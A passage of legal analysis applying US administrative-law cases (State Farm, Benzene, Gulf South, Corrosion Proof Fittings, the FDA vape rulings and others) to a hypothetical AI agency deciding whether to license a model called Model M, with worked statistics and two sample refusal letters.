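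If Congress told an AI agency to use "objective" tests, red-teaming would probably fail the Sixth Circuit's definition, because the outcome depends on who is on the team. Tests in which people grade a model's answers could also fail. A multiple-choice exam run with fixed settings would easily qualify, even if the scores had nothing to do with real danger. The carmakers had also argued that the dummy was a poor predictor of human injury, but the judges did not rule on that argument because they had already found the specification inadequate.

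### The truck-brake tests

NHTSA's standard for trucks with air brakes required them to stop from 60 mph within a fixed distance, without leaving a 12-foot-wide lane or locking a wheel for more than a moment. The agency first proposed 217 feet and relaxed the limit in stages to 293. It defined the test surfaces by "skid number", a measure of grip, using 75 for a dry road and 30 for a wet one.

Truck makers and operators challenged those numbers in the Ninth Circuit's *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978). The calculation assumed a particular tyre that was no longer made, and the tyres still on sale gave different results. The original formula also contained a mathematical error. More fundamentally, a road's grip changes with time and use, so a company could not keep a test track at exactly 75.

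The judges adopted the Sixth Circuit's definition and held that the test was objective, since identical conditions would still produce identical results. They nevertheless held that it was not practicable, because manufacturers could not reliably reproduce those conditions. Stopping distance is roughly proportional to one divided by grip. Suppose a truck just meets the 293-foot limit on a surface of 75, and the government's track has worn to 70. The truck would then need about

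293 × 75 / 70 ≈ 314 feet

and fail. To be sure of passing, its maker would have to design a truck that stopped in about 273 feet on the official surface.

NHTSA replied that it actually tested on a stickier surface, with a skid number of 85, to leave a margin for error. The court said companies were "entitled to testing criteria that they can rely upon with certainty", and that informal assurances were not enough. It criticised the agency for not specifying the time between tests or the permitted curve of the track. Small firms that finish trucks on another company's chassis had a further problem, because the country had only four test tracks and testing one vehicle cost $2,000 to $4,000. NHTSA had suggested such firms could use calculations instead, but the court required the agency to specify an alternative it would accept.

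The court also objected to the standard's effects on the road. Most trucks needed stronger front brakes and an antilock device to stop within the required distances, and if the device failed, the stronger brakes could make the truck skid or jackknife. One haulier's spot check found that 65% of the devices on its new trailers malfunctioned. General Motors found that 59% were not working. NHTSA admitted that it had done no compliance testing in the year after the standard took effect. The judges held the 60 mph stopping distances invalid until NHTSA had better evidence that the new equipment was safe in use.

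An AI agency that ordered a developer to add a safeguard would be wise to check after release that it worked. A model's score also depends on how the test is set up, much as a vehicle's result can depend on how worn the test road is. A developer that does not know the agency's settings must allow for the least favorable ones.

A trial with human volunteers is even harder to reproduce, because each trial uses different people. Suppose Model M's true effect on novices is 17 points and the agency refuses any model above 10. With 30 people in each group, roughly 70% of trials would put the model over the limit. If the developer and the agency each ran one trial, their results would disagree about 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, even if neither made a mistake. Under the reasoning in *Paccar*, a developer could call such a test impracticable if the AI statute, like the vehicle statute, required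 practicability.

### Benzene and the missing finding

Benzene, a common industrial chemical, causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. Its statute required it to protect every worker from toxic materials "to the extent feasible". OSHA presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, so it set the lowest limit that industry could meet.

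OSHA had little evidence that benzene caused harm at 10 ppm. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be expected, and the three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm. But Dow's researchers thought the three had probably been exposed to other carcinogens at work, and they found no leukaemia deaths among workers exposed to much more benzene. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected that estimate and said nobody could yet work out how the risk changed with the dose, but still called the benefits "likely to be appreciable". Employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment to reduce exposure for some 35,000 workers.

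In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene exposure limit by five votes to four. The statute defined a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment. Justice Stevens took this to mean that OSHA must first find that the existing limit left workers at significant risk, because a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. OSHA had not made that finding, and the Court expressed no view on whether the agency's evidence could have supported it.

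Stevens also put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show it was at least "more likely than not" that a significant risk existed. He denied that this was a "mathematical straitjacket". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly insignificant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour. OSHA could decide what counted as significant, and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also monitor workers' health to check whether it had set the right limit.

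Antonin Scalia, then a law professor, described the ruling in *A Note on the Benzene Case* as a "three-one-one-four split" that settled no legal question beyond the validity of the benzene limit. Only two justices joined Stevens's passage on the burden of proof. Justice Powell agreed that OSHA needed to find a significant risk but did not join that passage. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally delegated its power.

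The requirement for a finding has lasted despite the split. A year later, the Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limit on cotton dust under the same statute. OSHA had evidence of how the rate of lung disease changed with exposure to the dust, and it had found the risk significant. After making that finding, it did not have to show that the limit's benefits justified its costs.

### One rat study

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) did calculate a risk, but a court rejected the data behind it. In 1982 the Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools. Installers pumped the foam into walls, where it gave off formaldehyde gas. The statute required the Commission to find an "unreasonable risk" of injury and support that finding with substantial evidence.

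Formaldehyde averaged 0.08 ppm in measurements from 1,164 homes insulated with the foam over the nine years after installation, against 0.03 ppm in homes without it. In an industry laboratory, 103 of 240 rats had developed nasal cancer after two years of breathing an average of 14.3 ppm. The Commission used both sets of data in a computer model to estimate the added cancer risk for someone who spent 16 hours a day in an insulated home for nine years. The 95% range was 0 to 51 in a million.

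In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit set aside the Commission's ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation. The risk model was supposed to describe the average home, but 827 of the homes measured belonged to people who had complained. The judges also objected to drawing a precise estimate from one experiment, reasoning that the predicted risk would have changed drastically if 20 more or 20 fewer rats had developed cancer. They said a prediction of "up to 51 in a million" gave them no basis for review. The manufacturers cited studies of about 10,000 exposed workers that had found no significant excess of cancer, but the court accepted that those studies were too small to detect a risk of one in 20,000.

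The point about the 20 rats is weaker than it sounds. The standard error of the count is

√(240 × 0.43 × 0.57) ≈ 7.7 rats

so chance alone would move the result by 20 rats only about once in a hundred repetitions. The real uncertainty lay in the step from rats to people, and from 14.3 ppm to a concentration almost 180 times lower. At 5.6 and 2.0 ppm, the same experiment had found no statistically significant number of cancers.

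CPSC asked unsuccessfully for a rehearing, arguing that a New York University animal study had closely corroborated the rat results and that the judges had wrongly demanded precise estimates. CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted* reports that the Solicitor General, who decides which cases the government takes to the Supreme Court, chose not to appeal but said he did not disagree with the merit of the ban.

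### The asbestos ban

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had unusually strong evidence that asbestos was hazardous, including a panel's review of more than 100 studies. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned almost all products containing asbestos. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

The Toxic Substances Control Act let EPA act against "unreasonable risk", but only through the "least burdensome requirements" that would give adequate protection. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit found that EPA had compared a total ban with no new regulation and had not calculated what warning labels or stricter workplace controls would achieve. To justify a ban, EPA had to show that the milder measures would not be enough.

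EPA had also refused to weigh the dangers of substitutes, some of which were carcinogens. An engineering study that EPA had commissioned did not settle whether brakes without asbestos would be as safe. By the agency's own figures, the ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million. EPA argued that benefits after 2000 made this worthwhile, but it had not counted them. For some products, it had estimated workers' exposure by analogy with other activities, and it disclosed that method only after the hearings, too late for anyone to challenge it.

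Congress removed the "least burdensome" phrase from the chemicals law in 2016. If it put similar words into an AI statute, the agency would have to explain why vetting Model M's customers and monitoring their use would not be enough. The trial of 60 volunteers would not help the agency explain this, because it tested unrestricted access. The developer could also argue that refusing Model M might protect nobody if other public models already gave novices as much help. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 in June.

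The same chemicals law made it easier for EPA to demand tests than to restrict a product. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1990), a year before the asbestos ruling, the Fifth Circuit generally upheld an order that companies test cumene, an industrial chemical, for effects on health and the environment. With a similar power, an AI agency could make the developer run the larger trial of Model M before the agency decided whether to refuse approval.

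### Why these agencies lost

The wording of the statutes explains the pattern better than the strength of the science does. EPA won *Ethyl* with incomplete evidence on lead in petrol, although it lost on asbestos with overwhelming evidence. The lead provision let EPA act when emissions "will endanger" health. The asbestos provision required it to consider milder measures first, and the vehicle law required objective tests as well as safer cars.

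How much an agency's decision depended on its number also mattered. The decision in *Baltimore Gas* depended little on the zero-release figure, but the insulation ban depended on the cancer estimate, and CPSC conceded that the ban could not survive without it.

Judges disagree about whether substantial-evidence review is stricter than arbitrary-and-capricious review. The Fifth Circuit treated it as stricter, even for rules made without a formal hearing. The Ninth Circuit saw no pressing need to decide whether the two differ. In a 1984 banking case, Scalia, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote that they require the same degree of factual support. The words "substantial evidence" in an AI statute might therefore make more difference in the Fifth Circuit than in the D.C. Circuit.

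An AI licensing law would almost certainly require a finding about risk. It might also require objective tests, and developers worried about arbitrary refusals would have reason to lobby for that. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves what "objective" meant, and the Sixth Circuit's definition would be an obvious starting point. The agency might then be unable to refuse a model based on most of the tests available in 2026. A requirement to use the "best available evidence", as in OSHA's statute, would give the agency much more freedom.

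The most likely difference between an AI law and the laws in these cases is who bears the burden of proof. OSHA, CPSC and EPA were restricting products already in use, and each had to justify the restriction. A licensing law usually makes the applicant show that its product is safe. The APA also supports placing the burden on the applicant if Congress requires a formal hearing, because it assigns the burden to whoever proposes an order, and a developer that applies for a licence is asking the agency for an order. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that under this provision the party with the burden loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

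### The burden of proof and Model M

Stevens asked only whether a significant risk was more likely than not, which does not require 95% confidence, a scientific convention. The developer would say that the agency has proved nothing, because the 95% interval for Model M, about −6 to +40 points, includes zero. But if the trial is the only evidence, and every size of effect seemed equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 92% chance that Model M gives novices at least some help.

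Whether it gives them too much help depends on the pass mark. Under one pass mark in the table, the agency has to show that the true gap is probably above the limit. Under the other, it can refuse the model unless the developer shows with 95% confidence that the gap is below the limit.

| Limit on the gap | Chance that Model M exceeds it | Agency must show that excess is more likely than not | Developer must show 95% confidence of compliance |
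|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 92% | Refusal justified | Refusal justified |
| 10 points | 71% | Refusal justified | Refusal justified |
| 25 points | 24% | Refusal not justified | Refusal justified |
| 40 points | 2% | Refusal not justified | Refusal not justified |

The choice between the two rules changes the outcome only when the limit is 25 points, and then only because of the required level of confidence. If the developer merely had to show that compliance was more likely than not, the last two columns would be identical. Legislators who want a precautionary law would therefore need to specify both who has the burden of proof and how confident the agency must be.

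A reviewing court would ask whether a reasonable official could have reached the agency's conclusion. It would not redo this arithmetic, so the agency would have some leeway. The *Gulf South* judges might still object, since they distrusted a single experiment with 240 subjects and Model M's trial had 60. The agency has one advantage over CPSC, because the Model M trial has a central estimate of 17 points, while CPSC's model produced a range with no most likely value.

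The burden of proof matters far more for the link to real harm, because there is no evidence of how often a novice who succeeds at the harmless stand-in task would succeed at the dangerous one. If the agency must prove that Model M probably creates a catastrophic risk, it could fail at this step even after a perfect trial with thousands of volunteers. It could make a cautious assumption, as Stevens allowed for carcinogens, but it would need reputable scientists to defend that assumption. If the developer must provide the assurance, the lack of evidence counts against the developer, and adding volunteers would not help.

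The burden of proof could also shift to the agency after release. Suppose the agency approved Model M despite its doubts, then tried to suspend it a year later because of the same trial. Unless Congress had said otherwise, the agency would have to prove the danger in a formal hearing because it would be the one proposing an order. The trial might therefore not be enough to justify suspension, even if it would have been enough to justify refusing approval.

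## Explaining a denial or a condition

An agency can read its statute correctly, have enough evidence to refuse a model, and still lose in court because it explained the refusal badly. Courts require a reasoned explanation, given when the agency decides, of how the facts in its record led to its choice. A decisive test result largely explains a decision. The trial of Model M was inconclusive, so the agency would have to explain why doubt led it to refuse rather than approve.

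### The airbag case

The leading case concerns the safety standard that had earlier failed because of its crash-test dummy. Over about 60 rulemaking notices, the government imposed a requirement for automatic crash protection, amended it, withdrew it, restored it and withdrew it again. Under the 1977 version, carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts, which attach to the door and need no action from the occupant. NHTSA expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and people could detach most of those belts and leave them detached. NHTSA decided that it could no longer reliably predict a significant increase in belt use, and that the requirement was not worth its cost of about $1 billion.

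Insurers sued. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co* (1983), the Supreme Court held that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. Justice White listed four ways in which an agency normally fails:

- It relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
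- Its conclusion is too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

An AI agency would fail in the first way if it refused to approve Model M to protect a competitor's sales, and in the third way if it claimed the trial had proved the model dangerous.

NHTSA failed in the second way. If people would detach their belts, the obvious solution was to require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. White wrote that "not one sentence" of its rulemaking statement discussed that option, and all nine justices agreed that this omission invalidated the agency's decision.

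The justices split five to four over the belts. NHTSA's defenders argued that "substantial uncertainty" about a rule's benefits was reason enough to withdraw it. White accepted that an agency may act on serious uncertainty, but said that it must explain the evidence it has, rather than merely recite those words, and, as a rule, explain why it is acting before it looks for more. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. The majority let NHTSA discount the surveys because a device in those cars stopped the engine from starting unless the belt was fastened, and because the buyers were not typical. But NHTSA had overlooked the effect of inertia, since a driver has to buckle a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working once someone has reattached it.

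Justice Rehnquist and three colleagues thought NHTSA's explanation on belts was adequate, though "by no means a model". Both sides accepted the agency's reading of the surveys, so the dispute shows how small the difference between a sufficient and an insufficient explanation can be. According to a Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Transportation later required automatic protection in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986.

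### Reasons given at the time

Lawyers defending NHTSA gave the Supreme Court several arguments against an airbags-only rule, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. White disregarded them because NHTSA had not relied on them. Under *SEC v. Chenery*, a court may uphold a decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave. The Court sent that case back in 1943 because the Securities and Exchange Commission's stated reason was wrong. The Commission reached the same result for a different reason, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. A developer that wins on this ground may therefore get only the same refusal with a better explanation.

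Judges will uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if they can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning, so a staff memorandum in the administrative record may supply the explanation that a terse letter lacks.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates the rule. The department could simply have stopped buying Claude, a milder step than declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Its lawyers told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that ending its purchases would not address Anthropic's work as a subcontractor. Judge Lin noted that the memorandum justifying the designation had not mentioned this problem, and that ordinary procurement rules seemed to cover it.

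### The APA's rules for licences

Section 555(e) of the APA requires an agency to give prompt notice when it denies a written application "in whole or in part". The notice must briefly state the grounds unless the denial is self-explanatory or affirms an earlier one. A developer that asked to release Model M to everyone but was allowed to serve only vetted customers could argue that the agency had denied part of its application. If the licensing statute requires a formal hearing, section 557 also requires the agency to state its findings and reasons on every material issue.

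An agency that wants to take a licence away has to do more. Under section 558(c), in the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, it must first give the licensee written notice of the facts that may justify the withdrawal or suspension. It must also give the licensee a chance to show that it complies, or to start complying. If testers found a way round Model M's safeguards after release, the developer would normally get time to repair them. The agency can skip these steps if the licensee acted wilfully or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". (The protections did not cover the June 2026 order, because Congress exempted export controls from them.)

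Nuclear law has a similar structure. The Atomic Energy Act, in GovInfo's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to follow section 558(c) when it revokes a licence, but allows it to recover nuclear material or take over a plant first in cases of extreme importance to security or safety. The NRC's *Revocation, suspension, and modification*, its rule for export and import licences, allows it to revoke a licence for any condition that would have justified refusing the application. An AI agency with that power would find it easier to suspend Model M over doubts it had when it approved the model, though it might still bear the burden of proof.

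Relying on the safety exception is riskier when a court must also apply constitutional due process. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit explained that officials who act before giving notice need a particular reason, and that a general appeal to national security is not enough. It cited a case in which seizing a yacht without warning was lawful partly because the owner could have sailed it away. A developer that could publish a model's weights overnight poses a similar problem. A developer that runs the model only on its own servers usually does not, although people could misuse the model while the agency waited for a reply.

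### Objections the agency must answer

In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court blocked a plan to reduce ozone that drifts across state borders. EPA had identified cost-effective pollution controls by assuming that 23 states would all adopt them and finding the point beyond which more spending would do little to improve air quality. Commenters warned that this point might shift if some states dropped out. EPA responded with a clause keeping the plan in force for the remaining states. Court orders then removed 12 states, which accounted for more than 70% of the emissions EPA had planned to address.

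Justice Gorsuch, writing for five justices, said that the clause showed EPA knew about the concern, but "awareness is not itself an explanation". EPA had not explained why the same controls would still be cost-effective with fewer states. It published a fuller explanation after oral argument, but the majority would not consider it because the Clean Air Act excluded material added after the rule. Justice Barrett and three others dissented because EPA's method appeared to them not to depend on the number of states, so the missing answer would not have changed anything.

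The ruling has limits. The Court was deciding whether to suspend the plan during the litigation, and it said EPA did not have to address every possible combination of states. The case also concerned a rule that EPA had opened to public comment, while the refusal of Model M would be an adjudication. But the same arbitrary-and-capricious standard requires an explanation in both settings, so the developer should put its objections in writing before the agency decides.

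The agency would find some objections hard to leave unanswered. Suppose it compared volunteers using Model M with volunteers using only a search engine, and the developer pointed out that novices could already use a public model that gives similar help. The measured increase would depend on the agency's assumption about what novices can already use, much as EPA's analysis depended on its 23 states. The agency could reply that the public model performs worse, or that the statute makes it irrelevant, but noting the objection would not be enough. Developers will be tempted to send hundreds of objections in the hope that the agency misses one, and *Ohio* gives the agency little guidance on which ones it can safely ignore.

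### Conditions

An agency must have power to impose the particular condition, as well as power to license models generally. The APA's definition of licensing includes "limitation" and "conditioning", and section 558(b) forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order that the law does not authorise.

The agency must also connect the condition to a risk it has found. In *Escondido Mutual Water Company v. La Jolla Band of Mission Indians* (1984), the Supreme Court considered conditions that the Interior Secretary could set on a hydroelectric licence to protect Indian reservations. The Court said that judges should uphold such conditions if they were reasonably related to that purpose, consistent with the statute and supported by substantial evidence. Officials who demand land in return for a building permit face a stricter test. They must show that the demand is related to the harm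 the building would do and roughly proportionate to it. That test protects landowners from uncompensated takings, and courts do not apply it to licence conditions in general.

The trial of Model M would support some conditions much better than others.

| Condition | Link to the trial | Alternative to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights private | Strong, because the volunteers had unrestricted use and nobody can recall published weights | Delay publication until a larger trial finishes |
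| Serve only vetted customers | Strong, because the volunteers were untrained | Block dangerous biology questions for everyone |
| Monitor biology-related use | Partial, because the trial did not test whether monitoring catches misuse | Vet customers, or sample conversations |
| Limit the model's coding abilities | None, because the task was biological | No restriction |

The agency could still impose the last condition if it had separate evidence about hacking.

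White repeated an earlier remark that an agency need not discuss every alternative "conceivable by the mind of man". But he faulted NHTSA for not discussing an airbag requirement, because its own standard already allowed airbags. By that reasoning, an AI agency should at least discuss the conditions listed in its statute, those it has imposed on other models and any the developer has offered.

When a statute requires an agency to consider milder measures, a court is unlikely to accept a bare statement that none would work. Before the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic under section 3252, Defense Secretary Hegseth had to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available and tell congressional committees which ones he had considered. He signed the determination and sent six identical notices, but the notices discussed no such measures. Judge Lin inferred that he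 had stated the conclusion without doing the analysis. The Pentagon called its procedural mistakes harmless, but she held that an error of this kind is harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the decision.

### When a rival's model is similar

An agency also acts arbitrarily if it treats similar cases differently without explaining why. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Securities and Exchange Commission because the Commission had approved two bitcoin products and then rejected a similar one without explaining the difference. The developer of Model M could rely on that principle if the AI agency had approved a rival's model with much the same abilities.

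An agency must explain a departure from its own earlier decisions, but it need not explain why it has not yet acted against others. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the Chinese drone maker DJI challenged its place on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". One ground for listing it was its recognition by a Chinese state body as a technology centre. DJI said that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan had the same status and made products with military uses, but were not on the list. The D.C. Circuit rejected the comparison, partly because nothing suggested that the Secretary had ever considered those companies and decided to leave them off.

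The first developer refused under an AI law would therefore have no earlier approval to point to. Pointing to a rival that had released its model before the law took effect would not help much either.

Weak tests make it hard to tell whether two models are alike. Suppose the agency had approved a rival's model, Model N, after a trial in which 10 of 30 volunteers succeeded with it and 7 of 30 succeeded without it. Model N's gap is 10 points and Model M's is 17, a difference of 6.7 points. The standard errors are 0.116 and 0.118, so the standard error of the difference is

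√(0.116² + 0.118²) ≈ 0.165

and the 95% interval is

0.067 ± 1.96 × 0.165 = 0.067 ± 0.324

or about −26 to +39 points. The trials do not show that Model M is more dangerous than Model N. If the agency set a limit between 10 and 17 points, it could say that it had applied the same rule to both models, and courts usually give agencies some freedom over where to draw a line. Otherwise it would need another reason for the different outcomes, such as Model N's developer keeping the weights private.

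### When the stated reason is not the real one

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned the Commerce Secretary's decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Census Bureau advised him to use existing government records instead, and predicted that the question would reduce responses from households with noncitizens by 5.1%. The Secretary considered the prediction inconclusive and accepted the risk.

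The Supreme Court found that choice reasonable. Congress had authorised the Secretary, not the Bureau, to choose between reasonable options under uncertainty, and he had explained why he disagreed with his experts. The head of an AI agency could likewise deny approval to Model M against the advice of the agency's testers, as long as the denial addressed that advice.

The Court nevertheless sent the decision back because the official reason appeared "contrived". The Secretary had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. One aide saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". Commerce staff asked other offices to request the data, and the Justice Department did so only after the Secretary contacted the Attorney General. Chief Justice Roberts said officials may have policy preferences and unstated political motives,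 but the Court would not accept a sole stated reason that did not match the evidence of how the decision was made. Justice Thomas, dissenting, said the Court had never before struck down an agency action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity, and predicted "an endless morass of discovery".

Judge Lin relied on the census case when she ruled for Anthropic. The memorandum justifying the designation was dated one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered it. The department first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during a military operation, but within a week it cited the risk of tampered updates instead. The day after the department completed the designation, the official who had written the risk assessment told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

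A developer denied approval on the basis of the Model M trial would seldom find evidence like that in the administrative record, and judges rarely look beyond the record. Because the tests are weak, an official who disliked a developer could find an inconclusive result to cite against almost any model, and a developer could accuse an honest official of doing so.

### Tests that the developer cannot see

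An agency has good reasons to keep some tests secret. If the questions leak, developers can train their models on them, and later scores will mean little. Questions about weapons may also be dangerous to release. Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary arrangement for frontier models, relies on classified benchmarks. But a developer that sees only a score cannot tell whether the grader made mistakes or whether the questions were relevant to the danger.

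Courts have required the government to disclose some of its evidence in national security cases. Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for vehicles, was also on the Pentagon's list, which bars companies from certain government contracts. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit held that the department should have shown the company the unclassified material it intended to use, and let it respond at least in writing, before making the decision final. The department could withhold classified material. The company did not have to show what it would have said or that its answer would have changed the result. The same court had earlier imposed similar duties when the president blocked a company's purchase of four others.

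A hearing would probably have helped in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon assumed in its memorandum that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that the department tested every new model before installing it, and that the company could not disable or alter the model afterward. Judge Lin thought Anthropic could easily have cleared up this misunderstanding if the department had asked.

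These protections apply only if the government has taken away a liberty or property interest. Hesai met this requirement because the listing harmed its reputation and automatically excluded it from contracts. DJI did not, because it argued only that the listing had shut it out of its trade, but it was still the market leader. A developer whose licence the agency suspends would have a strong claim. A first-time applicant would have a weaker one, especially if Congress gave the agency wide discretion to refuse. It might need to rely on the hearing provisions of the licensing statute instead.

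A court can also examine secret evidence itself. The law behind the Pentagon's list lets the government show classified material to the judge alone. In DJI's case, the Secretary blacked out his entire explanation for finding that the company contributed to China's defence industry. The trial judge upheld the finding on the public record without reading the secret version. The D.C. Circuit held that the public record did not support the finding and sent the case back. An AI agency could defend a refusal in the same way if Congress allowed it, but a judge reading classified biology questions without the developer's experts would struggle to spot a flawed question.

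If the agency relied on test questions that it withholds only to stop developers training on them, the rule in *Hesai* would seem to require disclosure because the questions are not classified, and disclosure could make the test useless. The agency might instead disclose its method, sample questions and Model M's answers, and let an independent expert inspect the rest under a confidentiality order. No court has decided whether that would be enough for an AI test.

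### Two letters refusing Model M

Suppose the developer has applied to publish Model M's weights, and the licensing statute requires the applicant to show that its model does not present a catastrophic risk. The agency might refuse in a letter like this:

> We have reviewed your application to publish the weights of Model M, including the results of our volunteer trial. The results leave substantial uncertainty about whether the model would help untrained people do dangerous biological work. Based on our expert judgement and the severity of the possible harm, we deny your application.

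A court would probably send this back. The agency recites "substantial uncertainty", as NHTSA did, without explaining what the trial found or why doubt should lead to refusal. It does not mention any alternative. The letter might survive if a staff memorandum in the record supplied those reasons. A second letter could rest on exactly the same evidence:

> In our trial, 12 of 30 volunteers using Model M completed a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, compared with 7 of 30 without it. This does not show that Model M helps novices, because chance could explain the difference. We also cannot tell from the trial how many people who complete the stand-in could complete the real task. Outside biologists advised us that the hardest steps are similar, and we have placed their advice in the record. The results are compatible with an increase of up to 40 percentage points, and you have not shown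 that the increase is below 25 points, the limit we justify in the attached memorandum. **We refuse publication now because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a larger trial would take about four months, and we could then approve the model if it gives little help.** We considered approving use by vetted customers on your own servers. You told us that you did not want that licence, but we will consider an application if you change your mind. You said that public models help novices as much, but you sent no comparison, and we have approved no model with similar results.

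A court would probably uphold this letter because of the sentence in bold. Everything before it is compatible with either approval or refusal. The bolded sentence explains why the agency resolved the doubt against the developer, and why it wants more evidence before publication instead of afterwards. The developer's lawyers could quote the agency's admissions, but those admissions also make it hard to argue that the agency misread its own trial.

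The bold sentence would not justify every refusal. If the developer had asked only to run Model M on its own servers, the agency could shut off access later, so the point about recalling weights would not apply. The agency would need a different reason, such as evidence that a user could get all the dangerous help in a single afternoon.

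## Criteria that change or were never published

The better of the two letters refusing Model M relied on a limit of 25 percentage points. The developer might have first seen that number in the letter, after designing its application and perhaps running its own trial. An agency without validated test criteria will often surprise applicants like this, because it works out what it wants partly by reading their applications. The FDA did so with e-cigarettes, and the lawsuits that followed are the closest precedent for an AI agency that must judge a new kind of product before it has settled on a test.

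### 6.5 million products

Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell any tobacco product that was not on the US market on 15 February 2007. The agency must refuse unless the applicant shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". It weighs the chance that the product will lead smokers to quit against the chance that it will lead other people to start. The evidence can be "well-controlled investigations" or other "valid scientific evidence" that the FDA finds sufficient. Congress did not say how many extra quitters would justify one extra teenage user.

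In 2016 the FDA extended the Act to e-cigarettes, which made it illegal to sell nearly all of them without its permission. It postponed enforcement, and a court eventually set a deadline of 9 September 2020 for applications. More than 500 companies applied, for over 6.5 million products, according to the Supreme Court opinion excerpted in Hickman, Pierce and Walker's *Federal Administrative Law Cases and Materials* (2025). In its first wave of decisions a year later, the FDA refused 320 applicants and about 1.2 million products. By May 2026 it had authorised 45 e-cigarettes in total.

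The FDA worried mainly about flavour. Among high-school students who used e-cigarettes in 2020, 84.7% used a flavoured one. The agency reasoned that sweet flavours put young people at extra risk, which only an extra benefit to adult smokers could offset. So it wanted evidence that each flavoured product was better than a tobacco-flavoured one at helping adults give up cigarettes. Courts call this requirement the comparative-efficacy standard. An applicant could meet it with a randomised trial, a longitudinal cohort study (which follows the same people over time) or other equally reliable evidence.

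### What the FDA had told applicants

Before the deadline, the FDA had held public meetings and published long guidance documents, but it had never explicitly stated that standard.

| Subject | What the FDA said beforehand | What it did in the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Type of study | In 2018, "no specific studies" required; in 2019, literature reviews acceptable but "less robust" | Rejected applications without a trial, a cohort study or other robust evidence |
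| Comparison | Applicants could choose which products to compare with theirs, if they justified the choice | Required a comparison with tobacco-flavoured products |
| Type of device | In 2020, enforcement would concentrate on flavoured cartridges, which teenagers preferred | Treated bottled liquids the same way as cartridges |
| Marketing plans | Plans to keep products from minors were "critical" | Did not evaluate them, "for the sake of efficiency" |

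The FDA's internal position also changed. A memorandum of 9 July 2021 called the lack of a randomised trial or cohort study a "fatal flaw". A second memorandum, dated 17 August, allowed for other kinds of study, but the FDA withdrew it eight days later. The agency had proposed a formal regulation on the contents of applications in 2019 but did not adopt it until 5 October 2021, after it had begun refusing applications.

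Two makers of flavoured liquids, Triton and Vapetasia, sued the FDA. In *Wages and White Lion Invest v. FDA* (2024), the full Fifth Circuit ruled for them, with five judges dissenting. The majority thought the FDA had pulled a "regulatory switcheroo" (quoted in Howe, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*) by giving companies instructions, ignoring those instructions, and then blaming the companies for following them.

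### The change-in-position test

In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of that reasoning. Justice Alito treated the complaints about surprise as a single claim that the agency had changed its position. He asked whether the FDA had changed an existing policy and, if so, whether it had shown that it knew it was changing course and given good reasons. The agency does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one, but it must consider "serious reliance interests", meaning investments that people made because they trusted the old policy.

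The Court found that the FDA had made no commitment about the type of study required. Officials had discussed many kinds of evidence without saying which would be enough. The Court conceded that nobody had told applicants to compare sweet flavours with tobacco, but called the requirement a "natural consequence" of guidance that stressed both comparisons and the danger of sweet flavours. Triton and Vapetasia had tried to make such comparisons, which suggested that they had understood the requirement.

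The FDA's 2020 statement about cartridges only set enforcement priorities and did not commit the agency to leaving other devices alone. Even if the statement counted as a change, the FDA had a good reason, because teenagers had moved from flavoured cartridges to flavoured disposable devices. The FDA said that the "fatal flaw" memorandum had played no part in the decisions, and the justices would not question that assurance without a strong showing of bad faith.

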